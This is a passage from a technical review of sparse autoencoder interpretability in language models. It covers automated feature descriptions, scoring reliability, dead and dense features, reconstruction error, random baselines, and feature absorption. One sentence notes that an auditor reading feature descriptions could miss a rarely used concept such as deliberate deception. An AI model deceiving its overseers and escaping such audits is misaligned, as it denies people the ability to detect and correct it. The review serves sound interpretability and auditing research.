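A vague description does badly on this score because it also covers the near misses. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, the agent scored 91.4% on inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. On a separate score for outputs, the agent reached 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' second method.

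Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe how an agent refines feature descriptions and what happens when refinement fails. The agent corrected one description from expressions of technical knowledge to informal French. For another feature, it found several candidates, including code and equations and medical research, but none was clearly best, and it flagged the feature as having several meanings. A refined description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures overstate the benefit of refinement, because up to four refined descriptions were compared with a single original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would still rank first 80% of the time. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that when the original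 won, the feature itself was typically ill-defined or had several meanings, so every description did about equally well.

### Models trained to put activations into words

Another approach gives the feature's direction straight to a language model instead of showing it passages. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, inserted directions from Llama 3.1 8B into a copy of the same model, where the vector for a word would normally go, and trained the copy to produce each feature's Neuronpedia description. On features not seen in training, a judge gave the copy's descriptions 76 out of 100 for similarity to the Neuronpedia ones. Qwen3-8B, a different model of about the same size, scored 70 after the same kind of training, and Llama without this training scored 40.

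Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so a good part of the result requires no insight into the new feature. Li, Guo and colleagues also ran a simulation test, which doesn't need an existing description of the feature. The trained model scored 45 on that test, about the same as the 43 scored by the Neuronpedia descriptions it had learned from.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the feature's direction to the model's activations partway through and train only the later layers. With Gemma 3 27B, the largest model they used, the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of a broad sample of well-described features from layer 16. The figure was about 25% for layer 53, and below 10% for late layers of the 1B model. Disagreement doesn't prove that the new description is wrong, since Neuronpedia's are also only inferences from passages.

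The choice of training data is a problem for unfamiliar features. Meng and colleagues kept only features whose passages shared a coherent pattern and whose descriptions were specific and consistent with the evidence. This is a reasonable way to remove bad labels, but it also removes every feature that the original explainer failed to explain. The trained model might still produce a useful description of such a feature, but researchers would have no trusted description to compare it with, so they would have to test its predictions about the feature's activity or effects.

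### Why familiar descriptions win

An explainer can only use words it knows, and the usual instructions restrict it further. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to be concise and not to list possible descriptions, and they let it ignore uninformative passages. An explainer with these instructions would be unlikely to capture a concept that people need several pages to describe.

Researchers may then filter out uninteresting descriptions. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model rates each feature from 1 to 5 for how helpful it is in understanding the behavior of AI agents, and the pipeline drops anything below 3. The same paper reports that features that are uninteresting on their own can reveal meaningful patterns when grouped, but the pipeline filters features before grouping them, so it could easily drop one whose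 importance is not yet clear.

Vague descriptions are a subtler problem, because they can score well. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", which could apply to almost any English sentence. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it picked out the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because it didn't indicate which sentences would activate the feature.

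Detection can also be too easy, because the inactive passages are usually random. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, scores each description on 50 active passages and 50 random ones. The description "negative contractions" would do fairly well on such a test even if the feature responded only to "can't". The scorer would accept every passage with "can't" and reject most of the random ones, and few passages would show that "don't" has no effect. An unfamiliar concept that overlaps with a familiar one could get the familiar name and a good score in the same way.

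The passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead people too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone using just one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and a plausible name for the neuron.

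Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets came from a neuron or a random direction in the network's activity and which were chosen at random. Both people found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but only 14% of random sets. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

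They attribute this illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors and have something in common, even if the direction has no general meaning. SAE features are inactive on most text, so the BERT percentages may not apply to them, but there is still a risk in naming a feature from its top passages in one dataset. The risk is just as high for someone looking for a new concept as for someone expecting a familiar one, because a strange pattern in ten sentences may also come from the dataset.

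### What a low score means

An incoherent feature is likely to get a low score, but so is a coherent one if the explainer is weak or the sample is unrepresentative. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object to all scores that depend on a description for this reason. They also question the assumption that an interpretable feature can always be described in a few words.

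The sample matters more than one might expect. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

A reliability near 1 means that some features consistently score higher than others, and a reliability near 0 means that the differences are mostly noise. (The estimate can fall slightly below 0.) With new activating passages drawn from the same texts, the reliability of detection scores was 0.18 for the small model Pythia 160M and 0.07 for Apertus 8B. The reliability of simulation scores was slightly negative for both models. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions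 mattered much less, with reliabilities above 0.8 for both scores.

Average scores stayed fairly stable throughout, so they can still support rough claims about a whole dictionary. But a single low score is poor evidence that a particular feature matches no existing human concept. The first step is to rescore the feature on new passages and, because of the BERT result, on other kinds of text.

If the score stays low, the next test is to change the explainer. Paulo and colleagues found that moving from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human explainers scored about the same as Llama 70B. So by late 2024, a more capable explainer no longer helped much if it saw the same short passages. Later gains came from agents that chose their own evidence, which suggests that many poor descriptions were due to missing evidence rather than incoherent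 features.

An agent can help to identify the remaining cases. If its tests lead to a description that passes, the problem was the first explainer. If several unrelated descriptions each explain some of the activity, the feature probably has several meanings. If no description works, the feature may depend on text further back than the 32 tokens in each passage, or have a clearer effect on outputs than on inputs, and researchers can test for both. A separate check uses no descriptions. People or models try to spot the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the feature. If they can do this for a feature that no explainer can describe, the feature is coherent.

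### Replacing activations with predictions

If descriptions captured everything about when features are active, predictions based on them could replace the real activations. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried this replacement on Pythia 160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to imitate one component of the sixth layer. Llama 3 8B then read each feature's description along with a passage and predicted how active the feature was at the last token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Paulo and Belrose fed these predictions into the transcoder and measured how well Pythia could still predict the next token.

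Even with its real activations, the transcoder set Pythia back to about the level it had reached after a quarter of its training. With predicted activations for every feature, Pythia did about as well as it had after 10 to 15% of its training, and replacing the component's output with zeros was about equally bad. An SAE in the same layer gave similar results. Using predicted activations only for the features with the best descriptions did less harm, but it was still barely better than setting those features to zero.

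Paulo and Belrose blame low specificity, which averaged about 80%. That is respectable on a balanced detection test, where a description with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity would score 0.85. But in the model, more than 32,700 features should be inactive on any given token. Wrongly activating 20% of them would add about 6,500 false activations to about 29 correct ones. Even 99% specificity would produce about 330 false activations, ten times the number of features that should be active.

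In the main results, Paulo and Belrose already corrected for this by rescaling the predictions so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as it should be. This removed most of the false activations but also many of the correct ones. When they based the rescaling on the exact distribution of activations, the rewritten model beat zeroing, so poor calibration explains part of the failure. A stronger predictor than Llama 3 8B would presumably help too. Even so, in 2026 Paulo and Belrose described the results as "mostly negative", and the experiment is a good reason to doubt that a feature is fully understood just because its description scores well. To get better descriptions, they suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that it has to identify what distinguishes them.

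## How many features are dead, dense or unexplained

Descriptions and scores apply only to features that activate. In many dictionaries, a large share of features never activate (dead features), and a small group activate on so much text that no short description fits them (dense features). Any figure for the share of features that match no human concept depends on how researchers count these two groups, and it excludes any network activity the dictionary fails to capture.

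### How features die and how researchers revive them

Training changes a feature's weights according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If the encoder's weighted sum for a feature is well below zero for every input, ReLU keeps the activation at zero even after a small change in the weights. The gradient is then also zero, so the feature stays dead. Under the TopK rule, a feature with positive sums can also die if those sums are never among the K largest.

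Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resampling them. At four points in training, they looked for features that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They pointed each one at an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly, and gave it weak encoder weights so it would not disturb the others much. This lowered the loss and produced more features that seemed interpretable, though each round caused a spike in the loss.

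Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an auxiliary loss instead. They took the part of the activation that the dictionary had failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂, and trained a few hundred dead features to rebuild it:

auxiliary loss = ‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the reconstruction of the error using only the dead features. The term has a small weight, typically 1/32, and increases computation by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialized each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the feature would respond to the same pattern it adds to the reconstruction.

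### How many features are dead

In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 of 4,096 features (4%) did not activate on any of 100 million examples. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the share of dead features rose steeply with dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% were dead in a dictionary of 1 million features, 35% in one of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million. The largest dictionary still had about 11.7 million live features, eleven times as many as the smallest, so most, but not all, of the extra capacity was wasted.

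Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead in a GPT-2 dictionary of 2 million when they used no remedies. With both the auxiliary loss and the matched starting weights, only 7% were dead in a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million. The models differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't give the exact effect of the remedies, but a large dictionary clearly doesn't have to have a high share of dead features.

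More recent rates range from almost none to most of the dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead features in standard dictionaries of 4,096 features, and close to zero with a constraint on how the dictionary trains. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) covers two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for searching. In one model's dictionary, 29% of features were dead when 64 could be active at once, and 4% when 256 could. An auxiliary loss cut the 29% to 0.4%. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) also found that sparser dictionaries had more trouble with dead features. These dictionaries took much longer to bring dead features back into use, and some never fully did.

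The share of dead features also depends on the network. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on many models and got almost no dead features for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer. They trace most of this to positions in the activation vector whose values are large and nearly constant. Suppose one value is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature that starts with a weight of 0.01 on that value has 10 added to its weighted sum on every input, so it is always on, while a feature that starts with a weight of −0.01 has 10 subtracted and never activates.

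More generally, let μ be the average activation vector and w a feature's encoder weights. Before training, the feature's sum is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second responds to content. Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each value. They derive the share of features whose sums start out negative on every input:

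share dead = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1, the formula gives about 1 feature in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it gives 39%, and competition under the TopK rule eliminates most of the remaining features.

The auxiliary loss can't revive features with permanently negative sums, because it also passes through ReLU. Subtracting the average activation at the start works much better. For AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of features dead before training from 98% to under 5%. In ESM3, a centered dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 features captured 73. Dead features can therefore make a dictionary miss real concepts. Centering was not enough for the genomic model Evo1, where 58% of features stayed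 dead because almost all the variation lay in four directions. The rates of dead features tend to be highest in biology and vision models, and biology is one of the fields where an unfamiliar concept would be most valuable.

### Dead or merely rare

Templeton et al. and Gao et al. count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens. A feature that activates at random, once per 10 million tokens on average, has a 37% chance of being counted as dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counts based on a single batch often mark rare, meaningful features as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) describes "dead" features that still activated occasionally, but less often than the cutoff required.

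A rare feature can still have a clear meaning. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle under the lungs). The feature was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description predicted its activity with an F1 of 0.97. A random set of 1,000 samples would contain no example of it almost three times out of four.

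Early dictionaries also had features that were rarely active and seemed to have no use. Bricken and colleagues found 292 features, another 7% of their dictionary, that were active on fewer than one in a million examples. Almost none of this "ultralow density cluster" was interpretable, and the researchers suspected that the cluster was an artifact of training the autoencoder.

In a replication published with that paper, Neel Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the dictionary's features were in such a cluster under a looser cutoff of one in 10,000. Nearly all of these features had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them activated on one input. Nanda could not interpret the direction, but it reappeared when training started from different random weights. He took this as a sign that it was a real property of the model. When he trained a dictionary that could not use that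 direction, a similar cluster formed around another one.

It is unclear whether the direction was an artifact, because a direction that recurs across random starts could reflect either the model or a consistent flaw in the training method. Either way, counting each feature separately would count one unexplained direction thousands of times. Gao and colleagues later saw no separate low-density cluster in their dictionaries, so training SAEs doesn't always produce one.

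### Dense features

Dense features are at the other extreme. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define them as features active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training creates them, Sun and colleagues took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions covered by the dense features, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Few dense features formed. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, dense features formed again.

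Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Because a feature's activation can't be negative, a dictionary needs two features to cover both ends of one scale. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs in GPT-2 but guessed that they were a failure of optimization, with one feature cancelling mistakes in the other. The removal experiment supports Sun and colleagues' view that these features come from something in the model, though it doesn't show that each feature is a unit the model uses.

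Some dense features have simple functions unrelated to topic. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Gao and colleagues also found position features in GPT-2, active on 35 to 40% of tokens. Other dense features promote or suppress tokens by first letter. Of the 100 tokens that one such feature affected most, 97 began with M. Another group has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, but removing some of its members changes how spread out the model's predictions are.

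The most interesting group for understanding unmatched features seems to change its meaning with the text. In one passage, a feature in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino and its opposite on the search for a buyer, while in another passage the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues turned up each feature while the model continued a text, and a language model judged which of the two the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when given examples from the same text, and in 71% when given examples from other texts. The pair may act as temporary storage for whatever the text is currently about. A standard explainer would then fail because it looks for one topic across all passages, even though the feature has a consistent role. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair represents some general property that is hard to describe.

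They explain fewer than half of the dense features they studied, and suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser features. Simon and colleagues' always-on features are another reason for caution, because they result from uncentered activations and the random starting weights.

Some researchers have tried to remove dense features. The usual penalty depends on the number of active features, so it is the same for one feature active on half of all tokens as for 500 features each active on 0.1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a penalty that grows with the square of a feature's frequency. This removed most dense features and slightly increased reconstruction error. But the team worried that the penalty might split each dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*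 objected that the dense features might together describe a real part of the model's activity, in which case splitting them could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less accurate.

Sun and colleagues' experiment seems to strengthen the objection. Even so, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) penalized features that activate often when they trained *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. Counts of unexplained features in those dictionaries should include fewer dense ones, partly because of this penalty.

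### What share is interpretable

The evidence for the common claim that most live features are interpretable is hard to compare. In Bricken and colleagues' study, one author scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Dead and ultralow-density features were excluded beforehand. The median range from a feature scored 12 out of 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is a median over ranges, so we can't infer from it what share of features passed. Weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong ones, and one feature could pass in some ranges and fail in others.

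Under the rubric, the judge also has to form an interpretation first and then give higher scores for confidence and specificity. A feature for an unfamiliar concept would probably score badly, however consistent it was.

Gao and colleagues give their impressions without a threshold or sample size. Most features in their GPT-2 dictionaries seemed interpretable to them, even on randomly chosen activations, but for GPT-4 they say a large fraction of random activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough. Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B counts neuron poles, so it can't be compared with either finding.

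How interpretability scores are averaged also matters. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which a few features rebuild the network's activations perfectly, while a huge number of others each detect one pair of adjacent tokens. Its average interpretability would be excellent even if no one could interpret the few features that rebuild the activations. They recommend also computing an average that weights each feature's score by how often it is active.

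An invented dictionary of 10,000 features shows how far the figures can move. Suppose 1,900 features are dead, 8,000 are sparse and 100 are dense. Each sparse feature is active on 0.25% of tokens, which makes 20 active at a time, and each dense one is active on 30%, which makes another 30. A description passes if its detection score is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, 10% of the sparse features fail, and at 0.8, 40% fail. All the dense features fail at both. The share of "uninterpretable" features is then:

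| What the researcher counts | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Live features | 11% | 41% |
| All features, including dead ones | 28% | 52% |
| Live features, weighted by activity | 64% | 76% |

All six figures are correct. The first row shows whether a typical live feature has a good description, the second shows how much of the dictionary is usable, and the third shows how much of the activity on a typical token we can interpret.

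The weighting also affects which features are worth studying. If someone found good descriptions for 40 of the 100 dense features, the share of live features that fail at 0.7 would fall only from 11.1% to 10.6%, while the activity-weighted share would fall from 64% to 40%. However, weighting by activity makes rare features count for almost nothing, including any that represent unusual and important concepts. Dense features also may not always be the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that interpretability tended to fall as frequency rose, but the radiology study found no correlation.

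### What no feature captures

Even a dictionary with a good description for every feature would leave some of the network's activity unexplained. This remainder is the reconstruction error, x − x̂, sometimes called dark matter. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained.

Researchers test how much the unreconstructed part of the activations matters by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared the result with setting the layer's output to zero. Their main dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty preserved 94.5%.

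By the same kind of measure, Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. However, they point out that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. They prefer to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts equally well. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction, it predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. So perfect descriptions of all 16 million features would still explain only a considerably weaker model.

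Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the error for a dictionary of n features fits this curve better when it includes a constant floor, r:

error = αnᵝ + r

They suggest that some of the activity has no structure for a dictionary to learn. When they trained dictionaries on random noise, they got an exponent β of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2's activations. Doubling the dictionary would therefore cut the error above the floor by about 16% for GPT-2, but by less than 3% for noise. If the floor is mostly noise, it contains no hidden concepts. But it could also contain structure that a sum of separate directions describes badly, and the curve is consistent with either explanation.

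At least some of the error is ordinary content that the dictionary lacked the capacity to represent. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 only on clinical questions and answers. These explained up to 20% more variance than conventional dictionaries, which the researchers say use their limited capacity on frequent, generic patterns.

Researchers who trace a model's computation from feature to feature can add the error back as an "error node", which stands for everything the dictionary missed at that point. This keeps the model's output unchanged, but error nodes have no description. If much of an answer depends on them, the trace shows where the unexplained activity enters but not what it represents.

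Someone who audits a model by reading its feature descriptions could miss a concept that the model uses only in rare situations, which might include deliberate deception. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, that concept could be among the 460 features (11%) that they excluded as dead or ultralow-density, or in the reconstruction error, which the descriptions don't cover.

The auditor can test a specific behavior more directly by running the model on a reconstruction that uses only the features with good descriptions. If the behavior remains, those features are enough to produce it. If it disappears, it may depend on features without good descriptions or on the reconstruction error, but it could also disappear because the reconstruction damaged the model's general abilities.

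## Telling an unfamiliar concept from an artefact of the method

A feature that still matches no known concept after researchers have tried better descriptions and more data could be an artefact. It might reflect patterns in the text that would show up even in an untrained network. It might be an accident of one training run, or the sparsity penalty might have merged two ordinary concepts or split off part of one. Researchers can check for each of these, although no check is conclusive for a single feature.

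### Networks with random weights

The random baseline for chess was reassuring because dictionaries matched the board far better for a trained network than for a random one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result for language models.

They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each. One version was the trained model, and another was the same model before training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the word "whale" had a different vector each time it appeared.

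Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each dictionary, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. They report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores could separate trained from random one-layer models.

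In a random network, every "whale" starts as the same vector and the layers turn it into similar activations, so an SAE can devote a feature to it. The description "the word whale" is then accurate, although the network has learned nothing about whales. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve, or perhaps amplify, sparse structure already present in language, but they don't settle which. They also raise the fair objection to their own test that a random network does compute something simple, which the SAE may be describing faithfully.

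The features did differ in one respect. For each feature, let p be the share of its total activation that falls on a given token, across its strongest examples. The entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

is 0 if the feature responds only to "whale" and 3 if it responds equally to eight tokens. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so most of the features there seem to have been detectors for one or a few tokens.

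This helps least with unmatched features. A feature for an unfamiliar, abstract concept would respond to many different tokens and have a poor description, so it would have high entropy and a low score. The features in the control also had high entropy and low scores, because their inputs were noise. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need evidence of coherence that doesn't depend on a description, such as the test of spotting the odd passage out.

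A random baseline is therefore most useful against exciting claims about features that are easy to describe. It can also count against an unmatched feature, if the untrained network has a feature that activates on the same inputs. (The InterPLM project ran a related control on a protein model by shuffling its weights.)

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. In one baseline, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to activate them. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, and training adjusted only the activation thresholds and the feature directions. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

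The main tests used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 500 million tokens of web text. The headline scores were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results cast doubt on the scores, but they don't show that training a dictionary achieves nothing, because the baselines are only partly random. Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionaries had 73,728 features. For any given direction in that space, the nearest of 73,728 random directions will typically have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.09. The soft-frozen rule allows that nearest direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which can raise the similarity to about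 0.67. Researchers often count two features as the same when their similarity reaches 0.7. So a soft-frozen dictionary can learn a good deal, and the scores hardly distinguish its directions from ones that were free to turn any amount.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They made each activation by adding together about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, then gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, counting any match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The plain TopK rule recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible.

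The researchers then made some features much more common than others, which is closer to real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the ones in this test, but the test shows that a dictionary can rebuild activations quite well from directions that correspond to nothing in particular. Many features in such a dictionary would match no known concept because they aren't units of anything. These SAEs were also most likely to miss rare concepts, whether or not people already have names for them.

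### Features that recur and features that don't

If a network uses a feature as a unit, a second dictionary trained from different random starting weights should find it too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. About 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK dictionaries were less consistent than those trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is better seen as one useful way to divide up a network's activity than as a list of the features the network uses.

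Training several dictionaries and keeping only the features that recur removes accidents of a single run, but it can also discard real features that are rare. If each run has a 50% chance of finding such a feature, requiring it to appear in all five of five runs would keep it only about 3% of the time. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) instead changes the training, requiring each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This leaves less room for arbitrary solutions and makes the dictionaries of image models more stable.

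When a feature recurs, we can rule out chance as the explanation, but a consistent flaw in the method could still have produced it. This is why the recurring direction that Nanda found in rarely active features remains a puzzle.

### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different features. A small dictionary might have one feature for a broad concept, while a larger one has several for narrower versions of it, which is called feature splitting. Splitting is harmless if the broad concept was only a convenient grouping, but it can also leave a gap in a concept that the network uses.

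In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues described such gaps in features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had taken over the information about its first letter, an effect they called absorption.

The sparsity penalty encourages a dictionary to combine concepts into a single feature. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" by a direction s and "short" by a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. The word "short" then produces the activation s + w. A dictionary can rebuild this exactly with two features, each active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also rebuild it exactly with one feature that points halfway between s and w, active at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If it uses the single feature, the general S feature must stay off for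 "short", or the reconstruction would include s twice.

The remaining feature responds to words that begin with S, with a few exceptions. Nobody has a word for that category, so a researcher might well mistake it for an unfamiliar concept.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports a similar case in dictionaries for gemini-embedding-2, Google's model for turning text into vectors. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of examples with "ab", 88% with "ap" and 99% with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24%, 34% and 39%, though it was still active on every example with "ah". Three new features covered most of the missing cases, and the direction of each partly overlapped with the general "a" direction.

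When a feature has an odd pattern of activity, the researcher can look at the inputs where it seems to be missing and see which other features are active there. If those features point partly in the same direction as the original feature, the gap is probably due to absorption.

Features can be too broad as well as too narrow. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about Autobots, the robots in the Transformers films. The dictionary of 131,072 features had separate, clearer features for these. An unmatched feature in a small dictionary may be a similar mixture, and training a larger dictionary is one way to check.

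### The theory of atomic features

Disagreement between dictionaries could mean that networks have no true list of features to find. Peng and colleagues argue that it could also happen if there is one. They start by assuming that a network's representation f(x) of an input x is a sum of features drawn from a very long list of M, with at most K active at once:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

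Each a is a direction, and each z is the strength of that feature for the input. Peng and colleagues assume some conditions on the directions, and inputs that combine the features freely enough. They then prove that no other dictionary that describes the representations exactly can use fewer features per input than this list, and that any smaller one must sometimes use at least twice as many. They call the features on the list atomic.

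Their example is someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. They then have to combine it with a word like "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better.

Real dictionaries are much smaller than M and rebuild activations only roughly. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary should still find the most common atoms, provided its sparsity is right. If p is the share of inputs on which an atom is active, a dictionary of m features is guaranteed to find it when

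p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms after the m most common ones, and C is a constant. The guarantee is cautious. If the frequency of the atoms falls off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to find only about twice as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more than the guarantee requires.

The theory leads to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features:

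- **Common features should persist in larger dictionaries.** Of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary, 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when features were active, instead of where they pointed, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, managed at most 15% and typically about 1%.
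- **Very large dictionaries should contain both broad and narrow features.** For prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some broad features that had been lost to splitting came back.

Recovery of the prefix "a", for example, first fell and then rose as dictionaries grew. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed as many features per input in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest. This suggests much of the splitting comes from setting the sparsity too strictly, which researchers can avoid.

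The 70% here and Paulo and Belrose's 30% measure different things. Peng and colleagues tested whether the features of a fairly small dictionary reappear in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared all the features of two huge dictionaries, including rare ones. Peng and colleagues also found that more common features were more likely to persist. If both results are right, a common unmatched feature that fails to recur should be suspected of being an artefact, but a rare one may simply have been left out of the other dictionary.

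The results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from only two embedding models. The recurrence of features also doesn't show that a network learned them. Given Heap and colleagues' experiment, it seems quite possible that dictionaries for a random network would also share many features, because they would all describe the same words.

### Animals or shapes

Even a dictionary that passes all of these checks can misrepresent what the network uses. Suppose a network represents each animal by fifty variables for its shape, such as neck length, leg length and body width. A giraffe is one combination of values and a hippopotamus is another. To compute whether an animal can reach a high branch, the network uses the neck and leg variables, and it has no separate unit for giraffes.

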